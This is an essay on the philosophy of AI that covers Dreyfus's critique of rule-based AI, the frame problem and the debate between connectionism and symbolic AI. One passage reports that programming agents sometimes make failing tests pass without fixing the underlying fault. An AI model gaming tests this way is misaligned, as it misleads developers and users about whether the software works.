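Dreyfus and his brother argued that rules matter most at the start and that experience gradually replaces them. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, thought that people who have learned to tie their shoelaces still follow the original rule unconsciously. Dreyfus replied that by the same reasoning cyclists must still be using invisible training wheels. If the brothers were right, experts can tell a programmer only the rules they remember using as learners, and an expert system built on those rules will be competent at best.

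The brothers' evidence was mostly a description of what expertise feels like, but they also tried an experiment. Julio Kaplan, an international master, played chess at about five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own over a series of games. The brothers concluded that he could play fluently with his analytical mind fully occupied.

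The experiment involved only one player, and it is hard to know how much better he would have played without the numbers. It makes it unlikely that he was consciously calculating his moves, but it does not show whether he was following rules unconsciously. Herbert Simon held that masters recognise tens of thousands of familiar patterns, each of which brings a suitable move to mind, and a program could store such patterns as if-then rules. Kaplan's games fit Simon's theory as well as they fit Dreyfus's. In 1996 the psychologist Trevor Robbins and colleagues reported a more careful study, in which players chose moves while doing a second task. Repeating a word made little difference, but producing random letters or tapping out a pattern on a keypad made both strong and weak players choose worse moves. Players therefore probably do not rely on intuition alone, at least in difficult positions.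 Dreyfus himself noted that grandmasters who have time check a move before they play it.

The history of expert systems supports the brothers better. A team at two New York medical institutions spent years on a program to diagnose blood diseases, then gave up, concluding that experienced doctors recognise patterns they cannot describe in detail. MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for infections, performed impressively in tests. But according to Dreyfus, a doctor had to judge how ill the patient was before the program could determine whether to recommend a powerful but dangerous drug.

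### The author of SHRDLU changes sides

AI researchers had hoped to extend Terry Winograd's SHRDLU from toy blocks to the real world one step at a time. By the mid-1980s Winograd no longer believed this would work, and Dreyfus and Dreyfus report that he was teaching Heidegger to computer science students at Stanford. He explained his change of mind in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), which he wrote with Fernando Flores, a former minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile.

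Winograd and Flores argued that a programmer must decide in advance which objects, properties and actions a program will deal with, and that the program then cannot take account of anything else. In one of their examples, somebody asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and gets the answer yes, in the cells of the aubergine. The answer is true, but useless to someone who is thirsty. A programmer could define "water" to exclude the water in aubergines, but no single definition suits every purpose, and this one would mislead somebody who wanted to know whether anything in the refrigerator contained moisture.

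They also held that people use language to make commitments. Someone who promises a report by Friday takes on an obligation that others can hold her to, but a computer that prints the same words has promised nothing. They therefore wanted computers to help people keep track of their requests and promises to one another, and Flores's company sold a program for doing so.

Winograd's change of mind carries some weight, because few people knew better how SHRDLU had succeeded and how narrow its success was. But the point about blindness applies much less to systems that learn their own categories than to programs whose categories a designer has chosen. The point about commitment applies to both, though it concerns responsibility rather than ability.

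### Writing common sense down

Seymour Papert replied to Dreyfus in 1968 with a memo subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*, in which he made fun of Dreyfus's suggestion that an arm controlled by a digital computer could hardly be fast enough to play ping-pong. By 1988 an engineer at Bell Laboratories had built a robot that could play. Dreyfus had also written scornfully about chess programs, and in 1967 he lost a game to one from MIT. These episodes showed that he was a poor judge of whether computers could do particular tasks, but they did not affect his argument about rules.

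McCarthy raised a more central objection in a review of the 1992 edition, complaining that Dreyfus ignored newer kinds of logic. These allow a program to conclude that a bird can fly, then withdraw the conclusion when told that the bird is a penguin. This is a good answer to the charge that rules must be rigid, but it does not explain how a program would choose which of countless possible exceptions to check, which is part of the frame problem.

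Douglas Lenat agreed with Dreyfus that common sense was the obstacle, and in 1984 he set out to write it down. His project, Cyc, was meant to collect what encyclopedia writers assume their readers already know, such as the fact that when George Bush is in Washington, his left foot is in Washington too. Lenat planned for Cyc to learn the rest by reading once it contained enough of this knowledge. He gave the project a 60 per cent chance of success.

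One of Lenat's own examples shows the difficulty he faced: "Mary saw a dog in the window. She wanted it." Readers know at once that "it" is the dog. If the second sentence were "She smashed it" or "She pressed her nose up against it", they would know that "it" was the window. Dreyfus thought that readers work this out by imagining themselves in Mary's place, with her feelings and a body that cannot pass through glass, rather than by consulting facts about dogs and windows.

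He also borrowed an example from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. In some societies, anyone who receives a gift must wait before giving one in return and must choose something different, or the giver will feel insulted. Lenat's team could have added that rule to Cyc, but it would not have specified how long to wait, and a person with enough tact can invent a new kind of gift that everybody afterwards recognises as just right.

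By 2017 Cyc contained about 24 million facts and rules, more than double Minsky's most generous estimate, and had taken over a thousand person-years of work. It had found some commercial uses, but it never began to teach itself by reading, as Lenat had hoped it would. One project cannot prove that no list would be long enough, but Cyc is the most thorough test so far. Dreyfus predicted the outcome when the project was less than halfway along.

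### What the Dreyfuses made of neural networks

Dreyfus and Dreyfus welcomed neural networks as the rival that Newell and Simon's hypothesis had lacked. They praised Frank Rosenblatt, who built trainable networks in the 1950s, for seeing that it might be easier to let a machine develop an ability than to describe it formally. If a network could act intelligently in some domain without a theory of it, perhaps people could too.

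The Dreyfus brothers were not sure that networks worked without a theory of their domain. Researchers had searched some small networks for units that stood for features people recognise, with mixed results. In 1988 the brothers argued that any such features were accidental, since correcting one wrong answer could change what the units responded to. By 1992 Hubert Dreyfus had withdrawn this argument, because a network that had found the true structure of its domain would not have needed correcting. As a better test, he proposed checking whether networks that start with different connection strengths end up with the same features. NETtalk, a network that learned to read English text aloud, seemed to fail this test.

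Later evidence is less favourable to Dreyfus. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues reported that more capable networks are more alike in which things they represent as similar, even when some learn from pictures and others from text. Researchers also found internal activity for Texas in one of Anthropic's models, and Texas is a feature any person would recognise. Networks may therefore learn parts of a theory that nobody gave them.

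The brothers' main doubt was about generalisation. A network that has learned from examples must treat new cases of the same type in the same way, but it is unclear what counts as the same type. Dreyfus tells a story, probably a legend, about an army network that seemed to have learned to pick out photographs of tanks in a forest. It was actually distinguishing sunny days from cloudy ones, because the tank photographs came from a sunny day. Nobody has found a record of this experiment, but similar things do happen. In 2018 researchers found that a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays could also identify which hospital had taken them, and it did worse on X-rays from a new hospital.

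Designers could prevent such mistakes by restricting what a network could learn, but then part of the intelligence would be the designers' own. To generalise as people do, the brothers thought, a network might require needs, emotions and a vulnerable body like ours. They suspected that neural networks were only getting "a deserved chance to fail". In 1992 Dreyfus was a little more hopeful about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. He noted that one program had reached the level of a good tournament backgammon player by playing against itself. But he still thought such methods were highly unlikely to progress far in the foreseeable future.

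### The record by 2026

In 1972 Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four kinds and said which of them a digital computer could be programmed to perform. Machines have since done the following:

| Kind of activity | His examples | His verdict | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Word-by-word translation, mazes | Programmable | Done long ago |
| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, reading a typed page | Programmable | Done long ago |
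| Complex formal | Chess, Go, theorems that no routine method can prove | Partly programmable | Machines beat the best players and have proved major theorems |
| Non-formal | Riddles, translation in context, varied or distorted patterns | Not programmable | Machines usually do all three well |

His claims about hand-written rules have held up well for the last kind. Nobody produced good translation, conversation or recognition of everyday scenes by writing down facts and rules, although able people tried for decades. The systems that succeeded learned from examples. But he was wrong about chess, even for machines that use hand-written rules. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 without a master's sense of where to look, using rules that people had written and a search through some 200 million positions a second.

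His doubts about learning machines have proved wrong. Programming agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which involves deciding what is relevant in a large body of unfamiliar code. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, and driving was one of the brothers' examples of a skill. The taxis need cameras and other sensors, but they don't need emotions or a body much like a human's.

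The sentence about Mary is an especially clear case. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of similar pronoun puzzles, named after Winograd, who had published one in 1972. By the early 2020s language models were answering more than 90 per cent of them correctly. Lenat's side had once cited Madeleine, a woman blind from birth who could not use her hands to read and had acquired common sense from books that people read to her. Dreyfus answered, reasonably, that she still had feelings, social skills and a body that moved through the world. He could not have said the same about language models, which have none of the human body's experience.

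A defender of Dreyfus can reply that the models' background understanding comes from the people with bodies and customs who wrote the texts, and from the other people who rated the answers. Dreyfus had said much the same about the networks of his day, arguing that whoever picks the good examples supplies the intelligence. This plausibly explains where the models' common sense comes from, but children also get much of theirs from other people. It also cannot fully explain how a system proves a theorem that nobody had been able to prove, since no example contained the proof.

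Dreyfus also pointed out in 1992 that games, unlike everyday life, provide a clear reward. Mathematics and programming are like games because a proof checker or a set of tests can show whether an answer works. This may help explain why progress in those fields has been so fast. It does less to explain progress in translation or conversation, where success is harder to measure.

### What his successors argue now

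Dreyfus died in 2017, but some philosophers still defend his prediction. Ragnar Fjelland argued in 2020 that machines will never have general intelligence, because they do not grow up in the world with a body and a culture. This forecast is weak, since machines keep acquiring abilities that were supposed to require growing up that way. It would be testable only if Fjelland named an ability that machines will continue to lack.

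Others have changed the argument. Haugeland, who learned much from Dreyfus, wrote that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". Brian Cantwell Smith developed this idea in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He granted that machines are already superb at what he calls reckoning, which includes both calculating and recognising patterns in data. Judgement, in his sense, also requires a commitment to getting the world right and a willingness to give up one's categories when they do not fit the world.

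A difference of this kind could show in what machines do. Programming agents sometimes make a failing test pass without fixing the fault it was meant to detect, as one might expect of something that pursues the reward and does not care whether the software works. But people under pressure do this too, and developers can reduce it with better tests and training. If they eventually eliminate it, and an uncaring machine does the work as well as a careful person, then the ability does not require caring. Smith could still say that the machine does not really understand what it is doing, but that would be a claim about sufficiency, like Searle's, and no longer about what machines can do.

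## The frame problem: knowing what is relevant

Dreyfus argued that no set of rules could tell a machine which facts matter in a situation. AI researchers had met a related difficulty in logic. In 1969 John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes tried to prove formally that somebody who looks up a telephone number and dials it will get into conversation. The proof failed because their premises did not guarantee that the caller would still have a telephone after looking up the number. They called this kind of difficulty the frame problem. Philosophers later used the name for the much broader question of how a mind with a vast number of beliefs applies the right ones in time to act.

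### What an action leaves unchanged

Suppose a program reasons about a red chair in a house, using two rules like those in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*:

1. Colour(x, c) holds after Paint(x, c).
2. Position(x, p) holds after Move(x, p).

Somebody paints the chair blue and then moves it into the garden. The program can prove that the chair is in the garden, but it can't prove that the chair is blue, because neither rule excludes the possibility that moving the chair changed its colour. To exclude it, the programmer has to add a *frame axiom*:

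3. Colour(x, c) holds after Move(x, p) if Colour(x, c) held before.

The program also needs a frame axiom stating that painting an object does not move it. Since most actions leave most facts unchanged, a program with M actions and N kinds of fact needs almost M × N of these axioms. With 100 actions and 1,000 kinds of fact, it needs up to 100,000. Nearly all of them are too obvious for a person to mention, such as that opening an umbrella does not change the price of bread.

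Working programs usually avoided the problem with what Drew McDermott of Yale called the "sleeping dog" strategy. They changed the records that an action directly affected and left the rest alone. This is fast, but if a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and a spoon is in the cup, the program will still record the spoon as being in the cupboard.

Logicians wanted to state the underlying principle that a fact persists unless there is reason to think something has changed it. Classical logic cannot express this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. If a program has proved that the chair is still blue after the move, it cannot withdraw that conclusion when given the further premise that the chair was moved into a vat of red paint. The newer logics that McCarthy later accused Dreyfus of ignoring allow a program to withdraw conclusions. McCarthy's own version, *circumscription*,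 lets a program assume that the only exceptions to a rule are those its premises require.

### Load, wait, shoot

In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), McCarthy wrote that he agreed with McDermott that this kind of reasoning had essentially solved the frame problem. By the following year McDermott had helped to show that it had not. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried the solution on a very short story, now known as the Yale shooting problem. Somebody loads a gun, waits for a while and then shoots a man, whom later writers call Fred. The premises are roughly these:

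1. Fred is alive at the start.
2. Whenever somebody loads the gun, it is loaded afterwards.
3. If somebody shoots Fred with a loaded gun, he is dead afterwards, and the shooting is an exception to the rule that he stays alive.
4. Any fact that holds before an event also holds after it, unless the event is an exception for that fact.

No premise gives waiting any effect, so the gun should stay loaded and Fred should die. But there are two ways of keeping the exceptions to a minimum:

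| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | Only exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended story | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred dead | Shooting ends Fred's life |
| Unwanted story | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun not loaded | Fred alive | Waiting unloads the gun |

Reasoning backwards from the end leads to the unwanted story. Since facts normally persist, a program can assume that Fred survives the shot. It follows that the gun was not loaded when it was fired, so something must have unloaded it during the wait. Neither story contains an unnecessary exception, so the logic gives no reason to prefer either. A program may conclude only what is true in both, so it cannot conclude that Fred dies. Hanks and McDermott got the same result with two other logics, one of which McDermott had helped invent.

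Yoav Shoham proposed that a program should assume exceptions happen as late as possible. This rule selects the intended story, where nothing exceptional happens until the shot, but it works less well for explaining the past. In an example by Henry Kautz, a man parks his car and finds two days later that it is gone, and the rule implies that the thief came at the last possible moment. In *Temporal Projection and Explanation* (1989), Baker and Ginsberg based their solution on a different idea, that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about.

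Raymond Reiter returned to classical logic in 1991. In his approach, the programmer writes one rule for each fact, listing everything that could change it. For the gun, the rule might be:

The gun is loaded after an action if and only if either the action loaded it, or it was already loaded and the action did not unload it.

Waiting is not on the list, so the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. A program with 1,000 facts needs about 1,000 such rules instead of 100,000 frame axioms, but the programmer has to assume that the lists are complete. Lormand (1998), in *Frame Problem*, calls such assumptions implausibly bold. In a real situation, somebody might take out the bullets unnoticed.

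The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy judges the logical problem "more-or-less solved", since several methods now work well enough for logic-based AI. But Hanks and McDermott also complained that researchers already knew which story was right and looked for a principle that would select it, so the formal axioms tended to become "hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory". The newer methods do not answer this complaint, because somebody still has to decide which causes to list before a logic can work out what follows from them.

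### Three robots and a bomb

Dennett introduced many philosophers to the wider problem with a story about three robots, which opens *Cognitive Wheels* (1984).

The robot R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is also on the wagon. R1 knows this, but it has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb out with the battery. It fails because it considers only the intended effect of its action, which is the weakness of the sleeping dog strategy.

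Its designers therefore build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting. R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls, and is starting to prove that the wheels will turn more times than there are wheels, when the bomb explodes. Every action has countless implications, so a robot that tries to check them all will never act in time.

The next model, R2D1, can label implications as relevant or irrelevant. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until the bomb goes off. The robot has to derive each implication before it can label it. It needs a way to leave most of its knowledge unexamined and still notice the bomb.

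Dennett argued that better knowledge would not have saved R1D1. Even if it had known the probability of every effect of its actions, including a probability of 0.997 that the bomb would stay on the wagon, it would still have had to find that number among all the useless ones. He therefore rejected the suggestion that the frame problem is just the old problem of induction. Induction concerns what past experience entitles us to expect, and someone could have all the right expectations but still be unable to find the one that mattered.

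Scripts like Schank's deal with this by directing a program's attention to what usually matters in a familiar situation. Dennett, who had no solution of his own, accepted that people rely on stereotypes too. But when events departed from the script, people could fall back on a deeper understanding, while the programs often behaved like insects repeating a fixed routine.

He did mention that people make the task easier by checking their progress as they go. A robot that looked back at the wagon in the doorway might see the bomb in time, even if it had not predicted that the bomb would be there. It would still need to recognise that a bomb matters and the colour of the walls does not, but it would not have to foresee everything.

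### Fodor's argument from relevance

Fodor (1983), in *Modularity of Mind*, distinguished specialised mental systems, or modules, from the general processes by which people think and decide what to believe. He wrote that cognitive science had made "approximately no progress" on the latter, and he came to regard the frame problem as the reason. With some help from his later work, his argument runs roughly as follows:

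1. When people decide what to believe, the evidence can come from anything they know, as it can in science.
2. How much a given belief matters depends on the person's other beliefs and plans.
3. A computational process responds only to the form of the symbols it is handling.
4. The form of a symbol stays the same whatever else the person believes.
5. So a process that handles a few symbols at a time cannot tell how much they matter.
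6. A process that took in all of a person's beliefs at once could tell, but it would take far too long.

Fodor illustrated the first step by suggesting that botany might turn out to bear on astronomy. It does, because tree rings preserve traces of ancient outbursts from the Sun. He illustrated the second step with the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow, which upsets the plans of someone who means to sail to Chicago but not those of someone who means to drive. If people think in an inner language, as Fodor believed, the sentence for "no wind tomorrow" has the same form for both people.

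A program could compare that sentence with the person's travel plans, so the third and fourth steps do not make sensitivity to relevance impossible. The difficulty is knowing which comparisons to make without trying them all. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Fast searching does not remove the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins almost at once, but somebody has to realise that bananas and mandolins are the things to look up.

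Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, replied that nobody takes account of all the relevant evidence. For example, you might cook osso bucco for Granny because you remember that she likes Italian food and praises a restaurant known for the dish, but forget her remark that nobody can buy good veal any more. Sperber and Wilson suggested that people start with whatever comes to mind most easily and continue as long as the new conclusions are worth the effort. This works fairly well because evolution and learning have shaped attention and memory so that what comes to mind first is often useful.

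Their reply removes one unreasonable demand, that a machine be more thorough than people are. Fodor's objection to this kind of answer was that a shortcut still needs some way of determining where to look. Sperber and Wilson could point to the organisation of memory, but they admitted that they had no theory of memory of their own. They described what a good mechanism would achieve more than how it would work.

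Fodor also questioned the assumption that most things stay the same when somebody acts. He defined a particle as a "fridgeon" whenever his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes every particle in the universe. We can say that most facts persist only if we have already decided which facts are worth counting. Sperber and Wilson had a good answer. Learning that food is refrigerated tells us it will keep longer, but nothing further follows from learning that a particle is a fridgeon, so a mind that saves effort has no use for the concept.

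### Whose problem was it?

Some AI researchers were annoyed that philosophers applied their term so broadly. Hayes, quoted by Sperber and Wilson, retorted that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". McCarthy wanted to keep the name for the narrow problem and liked McDermott's term "prediction problem" for the broader one. Lormand reports that both McDermott and Hayes protested that the philosophers' questions had no connection with the original problem.

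They were right that these are different problems. Reiter's rules settle what happens to Fred, but they don't show how a robot should choose which rules to think about. Still, the problems are somewhat connected. Dennett, who apologised for taking over the term, suspected that solutions to the narrow problem only moved a deeper difficulty elsewhere. Reiter's approach fits this description, because it replaces the question of what persists with the question of what could cause a change. Giving the broader problem a new name would not have answered Fodor's objection.

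Harnad (1993), in *Problems, Problems*, counted well over a dozen problems that people had linked to the frame problem and traced the trouble to ungrounded symbols. His example was a program that seems to know all about a room, then behaves as if everything in it stops existing when somebody leaves. In his view, people had been reading too much into its symbols all along. This is a plausible diagnosis of that program, but grounding would not help R1, which failed because it did not use what it knew. Its symbol for the bomb could be connected to a camera and refer to the bomb without changing that.

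The version of the frame problem still in dispute is how a system can, without magic, act in ways that are sensitive to what is relevant in a particular context. Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008) gives a similar version.

### Relevance in language models

*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) turned this into a test for 13 versions of language models. Each model plays a guide in a city where ten things are going on, including children playing in a square, mimosa in bloom, trains running late and a block of flats that might collapse. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to say which facts affect the route. Then the path near the café closes, and the visitor decides to take a train to a museum afterwards, so the delays become relevant. Several commercial models scored consistently well over five attempts, while the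 results of small open models varied.

The test is useful for checking whether a model's assessment of what matters changes. But Oka had already done the harder job of reducing a whole city to ten facts, and a list that short can be gone through one by one, so R1D1's method would work here.

Other researchers have measured how easily irrelevant remarks mislead models. In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added such remarks to school arithmetic problems. In one, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The total is 190, but some models subtracted the five small ones. Such remarks reduced accuracy by up to 65 per cent. In 2025 Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that adding a sentence about how much cats sleep could make a model trained to reason step by step more than twice as likely to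 get a mathematics problem wrong.

These models are now old, so the figures are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026. Their mistake is still interesting because it differs from those of Dennett's robots. R2D1 correctly identified irrelevant facts but spent too long on them, whereas these models answered promptly but let an irrelevant fact change the answer. One likely reason is that nearly every number in a school problem is needed to solve it, so a model can learn to use them all, as schoolchildren often do.

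Programming agents provide better evidence than Oka's test, since nobody gives them a list of the relevant facts. An agent repairing a fault in a large program searches the files, reads a few, makes a change and runs the tests. If the change breaks something elsewhere, a test may reveal it. Dennett noticed that people check their progress like this, and doing so lets the agent succeed without predicting every side effect. Checking helps less when a mistake is hard to detect or impossible to undo, as it was for R1.

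Nobody writes frame axioms for a language model, so the logical problem does not arise. The model also has no separate step for selecting what to consider. In a standard transformer, the network compares each position in the text with all the earlier ones and gives each a weight that determines how much it contributes to what comes next. Training, rather than a programmer, has shaped these weights. The network can take in the whole conversation, up to some length, because the comparisons are simple and the hardware does many at once. Its general knowledge is spread over its connection strengths, and it does not have to search through it sentence by sentence.

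Language models do not refute Fodor's claim that a process working on a few sentence-like symbols at a time could not keep track of relevance, because they do not seem to work that way. They avoid the difficulty, possibly by what Dennett called a "cognitive wheel", a design that works well but is quite unlike anything in biology. In that case, their success would not explain how people keep track of relevance.

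But some philosophers concluded more broadly that no computation could be sensitive to relevance in an open-ended range of situations. That is now hard to defend, since these models run on ordinary digital computers and usually find what matters in conversations on almost any subject. They make mistakes, but so do people. Fodor's pessimism about explanation has held up better. Researchers can describe how a network computes its weights, but they cannot yet explain in general why the learned weights so often pick out what is relevant.

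## Neural networks against symbols

Language models keep track of what is relevant without handling a few sentence-like symbols at a time, and connectionists proposed in the 1980s that people do the same. On their view, a person's knowledge lies in the strengths of connections between simple units, and rules often just summarize how the whole network behaves.

### How a small network learns

Each unit in a network has a level of activity, and each connection has a weight, a number that determines how strongly one unit excites or inhibits another. In the simplest case, a unit multiplies each incoming activity by the connection's weight, adds up the results and turns on if the total exceeds a threshold.

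Suppose a network has to control a staircase light with two switches, so that the light is on when exactly one switch is up. If the switches connect directly to the light, no choice of weights will work. Either switch alone must exceed the threshold, which cannot be below zero because the light is off when both switches are down. The two switches together then exceed it by even more, so the light stays on when it should go off. The solution is to put a *hidden layer* of units between the switches and the light:

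| Switches up | Hidden unit A (threshold 0.5) | Hidden unit B (threshold 1.5) | Light (A minus B, threshold 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Off |
| One | 1 | 0 | On |
| Both | 1 | 1 | Off |

Here a person chose the weights. *Backpropagation* is a method for finding them from examples. It needs units that respond smoothly, so that a small change in a weight makes a small change in the output. For a network with one output, each round of learning goes roughly like this:

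1. Present an example and compare the output y with the correct answer t.
2. Calculate an error signal for the output unit: δ = (t − y) · y(1 − y).
3. Pass it back to each hidden unit. A hidden unit with activity h and a weight w to the output gets the signal δ · w · h(1 − h).
4. Change every weight by a small constant times the sending unit's activity times the receiving unit's error signal.

A hidden unit with a strong connection to a wrong output tends to get a large correction. After many rounds, the hidden units may come to respond to useful features that nobody specified.

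In a *distributed* representation, a pattern of activity across many units stands for a thing, and each unit takes part in many patterns. Similar things can have overlapping patterns, so what the network learns about one affects how it responds to the others.

Rosenblatt's trainable networks, called perceptrons, had only one layer of adjustable connections. In 1969 Minsky and Papert proved that such machines had severe limits. The staircase light is the smallest example. Hidden layers would help, but there was no well-known method of training them, and most researchers and funding went to symbolic AI. Several people independently discovered such a method, backpropagation. It became widely known in 1986, when Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams used it to train hidden layers. In the same year Rumelhart and the psychologist James McClelland published the two-volume *Parallel Distributed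 Processing*, written with a group of colleagues. Thomas and McClelland (2007) treat it as the point where connectionism took its formal shape.

### Learning to say "went"

The best-known model in those volumes learned the past tense of English verbs. Children first use a few past forms correctly, mostly irregular ones such as "came" and "went". Later they start saying "comed" or "camed", and if an adult tells them that "rick" is a verb, they will often say "ricked". Eventually they return to the correct irregular forms, but still add the regular ending to new verbs. Many linguists took the middle stage as evidence that children have unconsciously learned a rule.

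In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, Rumelhart and McClelland proposed that a mechanism could behave as if it followed a rule without containing that rule. They compared such a mechanism to a honeycomb, whose regular pattern comes from balls of wax pressing against one another.

Their model had 460 input units for the sound of a verb's basic form and 460 output units for the sound of its past tense. Each unit stood for three features, one from each of three neighbouring sounds. One unit, for example, was on for any vowel between two consonants that block the flow of air through the mouth, as in "came". Every input unit was connected directly to every output unit, with no hidden layer. All the weights started at zero. When an output unit was wrongly off, the weights to it from all the active input units went up by one, and when it was wrongly on, they went down by one.

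A toy version with eight input and eight output units shows why this could produce the children's three stages. Each input consists of one number from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. The regular output keeps the first two numbers and swaps 7 with 8, so 2-4-7 becomes 2-4-8. The one exception, 1-4-7, stays the same. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on the exception and a single regular pair, and it set close to 90 per cent of the output units correctly. Then they trained it on all 18 inputs. After ten rounds it gave the exception the regular output, 1-4-8, because 17 of the 18 examples were shifting the weights towards the regular pattern. After 500 rounds it got nearly everything right, including the exception.

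They trained the full model in a similar order. They first ran it through ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, ten times. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and ran it through all 420 another 190 times. Once the training set included many regular verbs, the model got worse at the common irregular ones. For about twenty rounds, forms such as "gived" were stronger than the correct forms. By the end, the model made almost no errors on the verbs it was trained on.

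The last test used 86 verbs that the model had never met. It produced "wept" for "weep" and offered "clung" as well as "clinged" for "cling", so it had picked up some of the smaller patterns among irregular verbs. On the 72 regular verbs, the score depends on how one counts:

| The model's response | Verbs | Rumelhart and McClelland's count | Pinker and Prince's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the correct form | 48 | Right | Right |
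| The correct form and at least one wrong one | 12 | Right | Wrong |
| Only wrong forms | 6 | Wrong | Wrong |
| No form strong enough to count | 6 | Left out | Wrong |
| Total right | | 60 of 66 | 48 of 72 |

Pinker and Prince counted the model's errors more strictly in *On Language and Connectionism*, a long critique published in 1988. They pointed out that the model failed to produce a past tense for "jump" and gave "membled" for "mailed", which no adult would do. Rumelhart and McClelland had already defended the model by noting that young children in a classic experiment gave the regular form of invented verbs only 51 per cent of the time. The comparison with children is fair, but children go on learning until they speak as adults do, and the model had finished its training.

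Pinker and Prince also objected to the order of training. The proportion of regular verbs jumped from 20 to about 80 per cent just before the model began to overuse the regular ending. They checked the records of four children and found that the proportion of regular verbs stayed close to half throughout. Children also don't need such a jump to start overusing a regular ending. Most English plurals are regular from the start, yet a boy called Adam said "feet" nine times before he first said "foots". This is the most damaging of their criticisms, because the model's main attraction was its match with children's development.

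Some of their other objections concern how the model coded sounds. It could learn to reverse a word, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as to leave it unchanged, although no human language forms words that way. It also had to learn from past tenses alone when the ending sounds like "t" and when like "d", although the same pattern appears in English adjectives such as "hooked" and "long-nosed". A different design might avoid these faults. The objection that applies most widely is that the model had nothing that stood for *any verb stem*, whatever its sound. Someone who knows the rule can add the ending to a verb unlike any they have heard, but the model could only extend what it had learned about particular sounds.

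Later evidence was mixed. McClelland and Patterson argued that children acquire the regular past tense gradually and that its use depends on a verb's sound and meaning, both of which a network theory predicts but a simple rule theory does not. In 2018 Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell showed that a modern network with hidden layers could learn the past tense almost perfectly. The following year Maria Corkery and colleagues found that such networks matched people's judgements of invented verbs less well than that result suggested. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) found it unclear who had won. Still, the model showed that behaviour that seems to follow a rule, including the characteristic mistakes, is weak evidence of an internal rule.

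### If John loves Mary

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), offered an argument that was meant to apply to every network. With Mary in place of their unnamed girl, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Thought is *systematic*, in that the ability to have some thoughts comes with the ability to have related ones.
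2. This is not a coincidence, so a theory of the mind must explain it.
3. Symbol structures explain it. If the first thought consists of the parts JOHN, LOVES and MARY, then a mind that can build it has everything it needs to build the second.
4. A network's representations either have parts of this kind, which its processes respond to, or they do not.
5. If they do not, the network could have one thought without the other, and systematicity remains a mystery.
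6. If they do, the network is only a way of implementing a symbol system, as a silicon chip is.
7. So connectionism is either inadequate as a theory of the mind or not a rival to symbols.

For the first step, Fodor and Pylyshyn compared knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. A tourist might learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who can say one can always say the other. They thought that reasoning was systematic too. Anyone who can infer that John went to the shop from "John and Mary went" and from "John, Mary, Susan and Sally went" can also infer it from "John, Mary and Susan went".

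People reason less systematically than this suggests. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, people see four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7, and must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Only about one in ten correctly chooses E and 7. In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox used a rule of the same form, that anyone drinking beer must be over 19, and about three quarters of people chose correctly. Fodor and Pylyshyn could blame the errors on limits of memory and attention, as they did for sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". But the two card tasks are equally long, so content seems to matter as well as form.

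This weakens the claim about inference more than the claim about thoughts. It is still very hard to imagine someone who could think that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. Phillips and Halford also reported experiments in which people generalised from the structure of a task alone, and found that two common kinds of network did this less well. The first step therefore seems right for simple thoughts, though not for everything people do with them.

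The third step has a gap that the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa later stressed. Symbols make systematicity easy but do not guarantee it. A programmer could write a symbolic program whose grammar allows JOHN before LOVES but never after it. Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that connectionists could only stipulate that a network with one of two related thoughts also has the other, and would still have to name a mechanism that ensures it. Supporters of symbols must also explain why the grammars in minds lack such restrictions. Evolution or learning might explain this, but they might also explain why networks are systematic.

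Fodor and Pylyshyn also answered the usual arguments for networks. Neurons take several milliseconds or more to fire, so a brain that recognises a word in under a second has time for only about a hundred steps in sequence. A conventional program might need thousands, so the brain must do many things at once. But in their view this concerns how the brain carries out its operations, not what the operations are. They noted that a VAX, a popular computer of the time, is also a network of elements that switch at a threshold, yet it runs symbolic programs.

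### Smolensky's reply

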